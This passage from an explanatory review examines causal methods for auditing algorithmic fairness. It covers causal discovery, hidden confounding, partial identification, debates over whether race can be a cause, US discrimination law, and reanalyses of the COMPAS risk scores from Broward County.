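Reversing one arrow, between race and age, turned the second effect from a disadvantage for non-white defendants into an advantage. But by common sense, race affects neither age nor sex. This rules out every graph that PC and GES allowed, including these two, because each had an arrow from race to age or sex. PC and GES probably produced these arrows because arrest practices can link race, age and sex among defendants, and neither algorithm can represent such a link. FCI's 5-point estimate, which treats age and sex as confounders, is the most believable of the four.

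Two studies can reach different results even when they use the same algorithms on the same survey. In the census income data, Binkytė and colleagues found no direct arrow from sex to income with PC or GES, but Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, found one with both. The two studies used different sets of variables, and Binkytė and colleagues also specified which variables come first in time. Zanna and colleagues' GES graph had no causal path from race to income, and their FCI graph left the effects of both race and sex undecided.

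*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 299 patients with heart failure to compare learned graphs with one that the researchers drew up with a heart specialist's help. The protected attribute was sex and the outcome was death. The best algorithm found 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections, and FCI found 7. Replacing the expert graph with FCI's turned every mediator into a confounder except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps.

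The indirect effect of sex changed from −4.5 to +5.0 points, and the direct effect changed from −6.9 to +3.2 points. Both estimates had standard deviations above 39 points with the expert graph, so the changes in sign could easily be due to chance. Chance is the more likely explanation for the change in the direct effect, because relabelling mediators as confounders should not alter that effect. The expert graph is also an imperfect standard because it relies on one specialist and contains cycles.

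A developer can sometimes build a fair predictor without settling on one graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) uses the equivalence class to select variables that the protected attribute does not affect. In simulations with ten variables and a graph learned by GES, its predictor had an average unfairness of 0.079, compared with 0.203 for one that only left out the protected attribute and zero for one based on the true graph. Chikahara instead groups variables into clusters, which makes the graph easier to learn, and lists the sets of clusters that an analyst might need to adjust for. The method then trains a predictor to reduce the largest unfairness found with any of those sets.

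### Varying the hidden confounding

A learned graph can still lack a factor that nobody recorded. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how unfair such a factor could make a predictor that is supposed to be counterfactually fair. It revisits Kusner and colleagues' law student example, in which the fair predictor uses the error terms of earlier grades and exam scores. The causal model assumes that these error terms are unrelated, but a hidden factor such as family support could raise both.

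Kilbertus and colleagues represent the hidden factor as a correlation p between the error terms. Since the data cannot reveal p, they choose a value and work out the consequences:

1. Fit the causal model with p = 0 and train a predictor on its error terms.
2. Fit the model again with the chosen p, and treat this version as the truth.
3. Use the second model to calculate the grades and exam score that each student would have had as a member of another racial group.
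4. Give these to the predictor from the first step, and average the squared changes in its predictions.

The average is zero if the hidden factor does no harm. An auditor can raise the correlation p until the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask an expert whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

For the law students, unfairness rose sharply at small correlations, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first sharp rise comes from a slight misfit of the model and the last from numerical instability. Negative correlations produced less unfairness. The researchers also used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. With three error terms, the worst case need not have every correlation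 at its limit, so they searched for it by computer. The resulting unfairness curve had much the same shape as the one for the law students.

In both tests, the fair predictor's worst result was better than those of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change with a person's race.

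This kind of confounding can also corrupt an attribution without affecting counterfactual fairness. Let x be race, G earlier grades and L the exam score, and suppose a hidden factor makes the fitted model overstate the effect of grades:

```
truth:          G = x + u_G      L = x + 0.5G + u_L
fitted model:   G = x + u_G      L = 0.5x + G + error
```

Changing race, x, from 0 to 1 raises grades by 1. In the true model, the change raises the exam score by 1.5, of which 1 is the direct effect of race and 0.5 comes through grades. The fitted model also gives a total of 1.5, but it puts the direct effect at 0.5 and the effect through grades at 1. Because these two mistakes cancel, the error term stays the same when race changes, and a predictor that uses it is still fair. Any linear model of this form behaves the same way, so the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured presumably comes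 from the curved relationships in their models or from the fitting method.

A hidden factor linked to race itself is more dangerous because it also distorts the total effect. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow for hidden factors that link the protected attribute to the confounders, the mediators or the outcome. The analyst sets a limit Γ on the strength of these factors, where Γ = 1 means there are none. Schröder and colleagues then derive the smallest and largest direct, indirect and spurious effects possible within that limit.

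In simulations, these ranges contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored the hidden factor were wrong. Schröder and colleagues also trained predictors on simulated data with a hidden factor behind both the attribute and the outcome:

| Predictor | Range of the direct effect | Range of the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
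| Constrained, assuming no hidden factor | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constrained in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

They also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders from a survey of inmates. An unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than white ones, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but cannot confirm that it removed the right amount of discrimination. Users must also choose Γ, and the guarantee fails if the real hidden factor is stronger than the chosen value allows.

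### Reporting a range

The ranges that Schröder and colleagues calculate are an example of partial identification, in which the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range without determining its exact value. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the idea to the COMPAS scores.

A small calculation shows where such a range comes from. Suppose a tool flags 30 percent of white defendants, and the causal graph implies that it would flag 50 percent of the same people if they were Black. How many would it flag only if they were Black? Let a be the share that the tool would flag either way. Then

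```
flagged only if Black = 0.5 − a
flagged only if white = 0.3 − a
```

Neither share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.3. Between 20 and 50 percent of these defendants are therefore people the tool would flag only if they were Black. The two rates cannot narrow this range further.

More information about each person can help. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study the share of patients whom a treatment makes worse off, and they calculate the range separately for patients with different characteristics before averaging. The same step works for the defendants. Suppose half of them are under 30:

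| Age | Flagged now | Flagged if Black | Flagged only if Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 55% | 85% | 30 to 45% |
| 30 or over | 5% | 15% | 10 to 15% |
| All | 30% | 50% | 20 to 30% |

Knowing their ages reduces the upper limit from 50 to 30 percent.

An analyst can calculate an effect under every causal graph that has not been ruled out and report the lowest and highest values, as Binkytė and colleagues did. In the religion example, the indirect effect is 0 under one graph and 30 points under the other, so we cannot tell from the data whether religion has any effect on the tool's predictions. A range can still support a conclusion. The total effect of race on reoffending in Broward County varied from 5 to 12.5 points across the learned graphs, so it was positive under all of them.

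Zanna and colleagues argue that auditors should accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result and state what evidence might resolve it. They also object to treating "this graph contains no path from race" as "race has no effect". They propose a standard form, the Causal Card, to keep such qualifications attached to a finding when it reaches managers or regulators, but they have not tested whether it works. They acknowledge, however, that an organisation can exaggerate the uncertainty to avoid fixing its system.

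### An audit with hundreds of graphs

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, combine causal discovery with a range of results. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so they let an algorithm find plausible ones and measure how much an audit's answer varies among them. They used the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County and trained three classifiers of their own to predict reoffending within two years. The inputs were age, sex, three counts of juvenile offences, prior convictions and the severity of the current charge. Race was not an input. The audit works as follows:

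1. Draw 100 random resamples of the 4,920 training records, with replacement, and learn an equivalence class from each.
2. List every graph in each class, and fit a linear causal model to each graph.
3. Use each model to calculate what the records of the 1,230 test defendants would have been if their race were different.
4. Give the altered records to the classifiers and count how many predictions change.

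Valério and colleagues ran the audit first without constraints and then with a causal order. In the second version, no other variable could affect race, age or sex, and these three could not affect one another. The constraints reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352. With the constraints, the results were as follows, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | White to Black: "low risk" becomes "high risk" | Black to white: "high risk" becomes "low risk" |
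|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7) |

These are large changes for classifiers that never receive race. Valério and colleagues conclude that the audit identifies racial bias with high confidence.

Although the intervals are narrow, the constraints made it less certain how race affects a person's record. Valério and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the graph by entropy. An arrow that appears in all the graphs or in none has an entropy of 0, one in 90 percent of them has 0.47, and one in half has the maximum of 1. The constraints lowered the average entropy from 0.59 to 0.26 for the whole graph, but raised it from 0.26 to 0.33 for the part the audit depends on, which consists of race and everything below it.

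The intervals can still be narrow because the audit changes race along all causal paths at once. As in the example with grades and exam scores, different linear models can contain different routes from race to convictions and still give the same total change.

The intervals also leave out any error that all the graphs share. The method assumes no hidden variables, so neither policing nor neighbourhood can influence both race and convictions in any of the models. It also assumes that race has no causes and no link to age. Race and age are associated in these records, however, and Pan and colleagues traced the largest part of their models' disparity to that association.

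The linearity assumption may matter most for the size of the results. In a linear model, changing race adds the same number of convictions to every white defendant's record, whether he has none or twenty. If that number is positive, the reverse change gives a Black defendant with no convictions fewer than zero. Random forests and gradient boosting split people at thresholds, such as between none and one, so a small uniform shift can move many people across a threshold. Some of the changed predictions may come from these unrealistic records.

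A simulation by Valério and colleagues shows how strongly the answer can depend on a constraint on the causal graph. They generated data with a protected attribute A and two other variables, which served as the classifiers' inputs. When they required only that A come first, changing A from 0 to 1 turned 58 percent of the logistic regression's negative predictions positive (interval 50 to 67 percent). With the same data and classifier, the figure fell to 0.4 percent (interval 0 to 7 percent) when they instead prohibited an arrow from A to the first input.

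## Can race be a cause, and which sources are wrong?

Better data would settle many, but not all, disputes about the source of a disparity. Some critics argue that a causal graph cannot separate race from prior convictions because of what race is. Even if it can, a causal path from race to a prediction is not wrongful in itself, so someone has to decide which paths a court or bank may use.

### Race and the facts that make it up

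Statisticians have an old objection to calling race a cause. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation": a cause must be something that an experimenter could, at least in principle, either give to a person or withhold from the same person. Nobody can change a defendant's race on the morning of a hearing. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards this as a practical difficulty that experimenters can work around, and argues that the real trouble lies in what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. Applied to the risk score, it has five steps:

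1. A graph with an arrow from race to convictions treats them as two separate things. It also assumes that each arrow stands for a mechanism that could change while the others stayed as they were, a property called modularity.
2. Splitting a disparity into direct and indirect effects depends on modularity, because the analyst sets race to one value for the score and to another for the record.
3. Race is not a bodily trait. It is a social status, and it consists partly of how a society houses, employs and polices the people to whom it assigns that status.
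4. If something is part of a status, it is not an effect of that status, and changing it changes the status itself.
5. If convictions are part of what race is in America, "the effect of race with convictions held fixed" therefore does not describe anything real.

The fourth step relies on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast this with Catholicism, which consists of things like Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and the authority of the Pope, so these do not cause the religion or result from it. A graph with "Catholic" in one node and Mass in another implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its present meaning and effects.

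Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the third step with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but few people would want a civil rights law against it. That would change if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers treated them as unsuited to it. From this, they conclude that the direct effect of sex is discrimination because of the patterns that a graph shows as indirect effects.

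The argument is stronger for whole societies than for single predictions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that it is easy to imagine one Catholic who rejects the Pope's authority. Likewise, an analyst can ask what score one Black defendant would get with a clean record, and answering does not require changing what race means in Florida. But if Black residents had always had white residents' history of arrests, the county would have had different policing, housing and politics, and race might mean something else there. A defender of the explanation formula can read it as averaging the answers to questions about one defendant at a time, with the county left as it is. The analyst must still decide how much of each defendant's life to change.

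### Changing the signal instead of the person

One reply is to study the effect of perceived race, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011. As Kohler-Hausmann describes the method, the "treatment" happens when the decision-maker first perceives someone's race, and everything earlier, including schooling and criminal record, is background that the researcher can hold fixed. Experimenters can manipulate perceptions. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

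Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that perceived race cannot replace race everywhere in a causal graph. An employer's perception of an applicant's race may explain why a qualified applicant gets no call, but not how the applicant became qualified. Weinberger therefore keeps race in the graph and changes a signal of it. The experimenter gives the applicant a name they would plausibly have had if they were white and leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. This works only if employers connect the name with race, so Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which people in their survey did not recognise as Black. Sometimes the signal disappears without an experiment. Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark.

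In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what people perceive when they perceive race. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names also led people to form beliefs about income and criminal record. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who holds criminal record constant removes part of the effect under study. The researcher may still want to do so, believing that people with equal records deserve equal treatment, but that is a moral view and the researcher should state it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such experiments. In an earlier article, Kohler-Hausmann accepts résumé studies as evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that equal credentials deserve an equal response.

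### Race as a coarser description

Another reply is that race can be a cause even if nobody could manipulate it. Researchers learned what smoking does to people without being allowed to make anyone smoke. This reply answers the objection that race can't be manipulated in practice, but not the claim that race and its supposed effects are the same thing.

Mossé and colleagues accept that claim for the sake of argument but hold that race can still be a cause. They compare race to the colour red. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson card because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Red is a coarser description of the same cause, not a second one. Similarly, they treat race as a coarse description of many finer facts, such as ancestry, appearance, name and schooling. They put race in one causal model and the finer facts in another, with a rule for which combinations of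 facts amount to which race. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of the finer facts.

This works only if every set of finer changes that counts as the same change of race has the same, or nearly the same, effect on the outcome. This condition is called causal consistency. The bird meets the condition because it pecks at crimson and scarlet alike.

### A classifier perceives no one

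These replies were designed for human decision-makers. The signal reply also applies to a program that reads a name or a race entry, since changing that entry is a form of the résumé experiment. It does not help with a tool that uses only convictions, because the tool is never given anyone's race. To treat convictions as a signal, the analyst would have to know how many convictions a Black defendant would have had if he had been white, and the same problem makes the indirect effect hard to define.

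The coarser description does not fit such a tool either. Suppose name, neighbourhood and criminal record are among the facts that make up race, and the tool adds half a point for each conviction. Changing a man's name and neighbourhood does not change his score, but reducing his convictions from five to three lowers it by one point. Causal consistency therefore fails, and "the effect of race" has no single value until the analyst specifies which facts to change.

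Perceived race is more useful for analyzing how the tool's data was produced, because the people who produced it perceived race. Weinberger mentions that the perceptions of earlier discriminators might account for an indirect path. An analyst could ask how many convictions a man would have if every officer and prosecutor he dealt with had taken him for white, and then give that record to the tool. This question doesn't change his childhood or schooling, so it is much narrower than asking what would have happened if he had been white. It is also close to what people usually mean when they say that biased policing has distorted a score. Answering it would require records of police encounters, including those that never led to a conviction.

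None of this affects attribution to inputs, which does not depend on what race is, but the objection undermines the labels "direct" and "indirect". In the worked example with age and convictions, 8 points of the disparity ran through convictions. Someone who considers convictions part of race would say that a tool using them acts on race itself.

### The path through prior convictions

Even people who agree on the graph can disagree about whether an effect through convictions is discrimination. Suppose 40 percent of each racial group commit offences, and the police catch half of the Black offenders but only a quarter of the white ones. Then 20 percent of Black residents and 10 percent of white residents have a conviction. A tool that flags everyone with a conviction flags twice as large a share of Black residents as of white residents, although both groups offend at the same rate. If the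 same people offend again and the police catch them at the same rates, the police will again arrest 20 percent of Black residents and 10 percent of white residents. The gap in the tool's predictions then matches the gap in arrests and does not widen it.

There is a serious case for letting the tool use convictions anyway. Everyone with a conviction in this example did commit an offence, and in both groups people with convictions are more likely to be arrested again. A court that ignored convictions would have to treat a man with ten robbery convictions like a man with none. It would also predict arrests less accurately, as Plečko and Bareinboim found with the Broward County data. Also, the police treated the groups unequally, not the developer or the judge.

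The record also omits offences that the police missed. Among residents without a conviction, a third of white residents have offended (30 out of 90), compared with a quarter of Black residents (20 out of 80). The tool gives both groups the same credit for a clean record, although a clean record is weaker evidence of good conduct for white residents. A county also has a harder time blaming someone else than a private lender does, because its police, prosecutors and courts all exercise state power.

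Kohler-Hausmann adds that a group's higher offence rate justifies a policy only if there is already a reason to think it fair to act on that rate. American courts often avoid the question of fairness by asking whether the authorities treated "similarly situated" white people differently. In 18 robbery stings in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. A judge still refused to order the government to disclose how agents had chosen their targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a comparable white person the agents had passed over. But deciding who is comparable means deciding which differences between the groups may excuse unequal treatment.

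In the example, the whole gap comes from policing, and it is hard to see how a county could justify jailing more Black residents because its officers watched them more closely. If the police caught both groups at the same rate and one group offended more, the case for using convictions would be much stronger. Real conviction records reflect both policing and offending, and we can't tell from the records how much each contributes. The path from race through policing to convictions is therefore the objectionable one, and a graph with a single arrow from race to convictions cannot separate it from the other paths between them.

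### What a regulator could check

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose a procedure for reaching such decisions. In their example, a bank wants approval for a program that decides on loans. The bank may keep the program secret, but it must disclose every input and how it obtains each one, and let the regulator run test cases. The regulator lists sensitive variables, such as race and religion, and everything that causes them, such as the religion of an applicant's parents. The bank can then ask for some variables to be "allowed" even though they are correlated with sensitive ones. To get salary allowed, for instance, it would have to show that business necessity justifies using it.

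The program is fair if changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed variables at their actual values never changes a decision. This definition resembles path-specific counterfactual fairness, but it requires the same decision for each applicant, not just the same probability of each decision.

A separate test looks for proxies among the inputs that are not allowed. For every combination d of their values that is common enough to measure, the regulator checks that

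```
| P(x) − P(x | d) | / sd(X) < ε
```

Here sd(X) is the standard deviation of the sensitive variable, and the regulator chooses the limit ε. In the county where 95 percent of group 1 and 5 percent of group 0 live in the north, assume the groups are equal in size. Living in the north then raises the probability of belonging to group 1 from 0.5 to 0.95, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the result is 0.9. The result for being young is 0.2 if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are young. With a limit of 0.1, a risk score could use neither input unless the regulator allowed it. The test measures information, not causation, so it also covers inputs that produce spurious effects.

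The regulator repeats the test among people with the same values of the allowed variables, because inputs that are harmless separately can be revealing together. If pet ownership is equally common among men and women but is associated with a high salary only among men, pet ownership and salary together reveal more about an applicant's sex than salary alone.

When a regulator allows decisions to depend on a variable, a fair program can become unfair. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everybody gets a loan. If the regulator allows salary, the test changes a woman's sex to male but keeps her salary low. Her impulsivity would rise and the bank would reject her, so the program fails. If salary were not allowed, the test would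 let her salary rise too, and she would still get the loan.

Checking every possible applicant is impractical, since a program with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They recommend testing a large sample of real applicants, because checking each one takes only one run per combination of sensitive values. The regulator must also watch for tricks, such as a bank encoding an applicant's sex in the last digit of the salary.

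The procedure makes the moral decision visible but leaves it to the regulator. Once a regulator allows the use of convictions, a score that uses nothing else will pass, regardless of what the police did to produce them. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that people dispute what counts as a sufficient justification, and mention the debate over whether employers should see applicants' prison records. They expect people who lose out to challenge the regulator's choices in court.

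### Conditions instead of groups

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should look beyond protected attributes to the conditions in which people live. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution that many people share and that social forces have shaped. One example is school funding per pupil, which a government can change to improve schools. A postcode does not qualify because it is only a label for an area.

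They criticise the causal methods on two grounds. Researchers usually leave addresses and local conditions out of their graphs, and the standard census dataset for testing fairness contains no addresses. The graphs also describe one person at a time, but people and neighbourhoods influence each other. If one resident's income rises, the neighbourhood becomes slightly richer, which can affect everyone else in it. Most causal methods assume that changing one person doesn't affect others.

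Tang and colleagues give the example of a model of college admissions with a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and an applicant's preparation depends on the region but not on race once the region is known. They argue that correcting for race alone can create new injustice in this setting. A preference by race also helps minority applicants from the rich region, who had good schools, and doesn't help non-minority applicants from the poor region.

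For a risk score, the corresponding condition is how heavily the police patrol each neighbourhood. Heavy patrols add convictions to the records of all residents, including white ones, and a county can change its patrols. Measuring patrols would also help to separate the effects of policing from those of residents' conduct. But the assumption that race stops mattering once the region is known is doubtful for policing. If officers stop Black and white residents of the same street at different rates, an audit of neighbourhoods alone will miss the difference, so auditors need information on both neighbourhood and race.

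### Which effects American law reaches

Disparate treatment corresponds most closely to the direct effect. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. In that case, the court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, requires only that race was a "motivating factor". To show that a government violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a plaintiff must prove that it acted because of the harm to a group and not merely in spite of it. It is not enough to prove that the government knew a score based on convictions would flag more Black defendants.

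Holding "everything else" the same can be ambiguous. In a 2020 case on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would have kept a woman married to a man, which suggests that the man's sex made the difference. But the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman, which suggests that it did not. The Court chose the first comparison, but Weinberger points out that facts about the individual cannot determine which comparison is right. The right comparison depends on what belongs to the category of sex and why the law protects it.

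Some causal remedies fail the flip test and so would probably count as disparate treatment. One is the counterfactually fair risk score described earlier, which subtracts two convictions from every Black defendant's record. The uncorrected tool would not count as disparate treatment, because it passes the test.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof that race influenced anyone's result. In employment cases, a plaintiff can win even if the practice is a business necessity, by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

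In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this doctrine applies to housing, but required "robust causality". The plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants are not liable for "racial disparities they did not create". Because the cause in question is the policy and not race, a landlord's screening program that penalises youth can have a disparate impact if one racial group is younger, even though race does not cause age.

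The size of the gap a classifier "creates" depends on the baseline. The tool in the worked example produces a 17.8-point gap compared with treating everybody alike, but it adds only 5 points to the gap in arrests. The 2015 opinion does not specify which baseline a court should use for a classifier.

| Doctrine | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | yes, if it comes from the use of race | only if someone chose the input in order to disadvantage a group | only if someone chose the input in order to disadvantage a group |
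| Disparate impact | if it comes from neutral inputs missing from the graph | yes, unless necessity justifies it | yes, unless necessity justifies it |

Federal enforcement of disparate impact has since shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate this form of liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. A month later the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by recipients of federal money.

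An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, and tenants can under the Fair Housing Act. Criminal defendants have no comparable statute. The disparate-impact regulations under Title VI covered police departments and courts that receive federal grants, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce them, and the Department of Justice has now dropped its own Title VI disparate-impact regulations. A defendant who objects to how a risk score uses convictions must therefore rely mainly on equal protection, which requires proof of intent.

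## Did race influence the COMPAS scores?

Researchers have used the same public records from Broward County at least five times to study whether race influenced the COMPAS scores. Their findings range from a clear direct effect of race to no causal effect. Outsiders cannot run Northpointe's program, so researchers have to infer how it works from the scores and the part of each defendant's history that the county publishes.

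### The records and their faults

The county sheriff gave ProPublica the scores of 18,610 people, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. The scores came without criminal histories, so ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. It found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. It counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

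Most of the questionnaire is missing from these records. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company (Northpointe's current name) objected that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the company's documentation to work out which groups of questions do count, and how many of the items outsiders can reconstruct:

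| Group of questions | Score that uses it | Items | Items in public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | general | 4 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | general | 10 | 0 |
| Vocation and education | general and violent | 12 | 0 |
| History of violence | violent | 9 | 8 |
| History of noncompliance | violent | 5 | 3 |

The general score, which produced the 24-point gap between Black and white defendants, uses 26 items besides the defendant's age and age at first arrest, and the public records contain four of them. The COMPAS questionnaire also asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, and race could well influence the answer.

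The records may also differ from the data COMPAS received. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violent risk. According to Northpointe's documentation, only the two age variables can lower a score, so Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered the wrong data or left some out.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the file of 7,214 people that most researchers use. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica should have dropped everyone scored after that date, but it kept those who had been arrested again. The file therefore contains 998 extra reoffenders, which raises the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

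This mistake has little effect on the comparison between the races. False positive rates stay the same because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest. If the mistake affected Black and white defendants in the same proportion, the correct rates of new arrest would be about 42 and 31 percent, instead of 51 and 39. The gap in arrests would shrink from 12 points to 11, and the gap in scores would stay at 24. But the mistake makes the tool look more reliable than it is. On the same assumption, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who were arrested again would fall from 61 to about 52 percent.

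Arrests depend on policing as well as on reoffending, and no correction to the file can change that. In ProPublica's tables, Black defendants were rearrested at 1.3 times the rate of white defendants. The same figures would appear if both groups reoffended equally often but the police caught Black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica based its accusation largely on error rates. Besides the gap in false positives, it found that 48 percent of the white defendants who were arrested again had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and defends the tool on two other grounds, equal accuracy and predictive parity.

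COMPAS comes close to meeting both those criteria, even in ProPublica's figures. The score correctly ranks the risk of two random defendants 62.5 percent of the time if both are white and 62.3 percent if both are Black. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 59 percent of white and 63 percent of Black defendants were arrested again.

Both sides can be right because the rates depend on one another. For any group,

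```
false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t
```

where p is the group's rate of new arrests, v is the share of flagged people who are arrested again, and t is the share of people arrested again whom the tool had flagged. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 45 percent. Suppose the tool had the same v and t for white defendants as it has for Black ones. Because white defendants have a lower arrest rate, their false positive rate would still be only 27 percent. A tool with equally reliable flags, which caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, would thus have a gap of about 17 points, compared with the actual 21.

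ProPublica did find one sign that the score is worse at separating Black defendants who reoffend from those who don't. High-scoring white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring ones, but for Black defendants the figure was 2.99. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

None of these figures can settle whether race influenced the scores, because they all come from the joint distribution of group, score and arrest.

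### Comparing defendants with similar records

ProPublica's regression comes closer to the causal question, since it compares defendants who are alike in other respects. It covers 6,172 people and predicts the logarithm of the odds of a medium or high score. For Black and white defendants, the fitted equation is

```
log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 [Black] + 0.269 × priors
           + 1.308 [under 25] − 1.356 [over 45] + 0.221 [female]
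           − 0.311 [misdemeanour] + 0.686 [new arrest within two years]
```

A term in square brackets counts only if its description fits the defendant. A Black defendant's odds of a higher score are therefore e^0.477 = 1.61 times those of a white defendant who matches on every other term. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score, but this holds only for the model's baseline case: a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. For similar men with longer records, the equation gives smaller ratios of probabilities.

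| Prior offences | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 26% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 45% | 57% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 76% | 84% | 1.10 |

The regression estimates the direct effect of race on the score, because it controls for criminal record and so excludes any effect race had through that record. It also controls for whether the defendant was arrested later, which could not have influenced the score. This can distort the estimate, because race and other causes of arrest become correlated among people with the same arrest outcome.

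In *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) instead paired Black defendants with the most similar white defendants and ran a regression on the matched data. They used ProPublica's file on violent recidivism, with 3,373 Black and white defendants, so their result does not directly concern the general score. They tried four ways of matching, two of which use a caliper, a limit on how different two matched people may be. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

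| Matching method | Odds for Black defendants relative to white | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.08 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour with caliper | 1.29 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance with caliper | 1.39 | 0.8 to 2.5 | 0.253 |
| Full matching | 1.87 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 0.005 |

Khademi and Honavar prefer full matching, which kept the most people and balanced the groups well, and conclude that there is strong evidence of racial bias. They suspect that the calipers excluded important cases, but their table makes this doubtful. All four methods matched 1,893 Black defendants, and both caliper methods used more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbour matching did.

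The four results conflict less than their p-values make them seem. All four point in the same direction, and a ratio between 1.3 and 2.0 is compatible with all of them. ProPublica's regression for violent risk gives a ratio of 1.93, so matching has roughly reproduced that result, with a wide margin of error.

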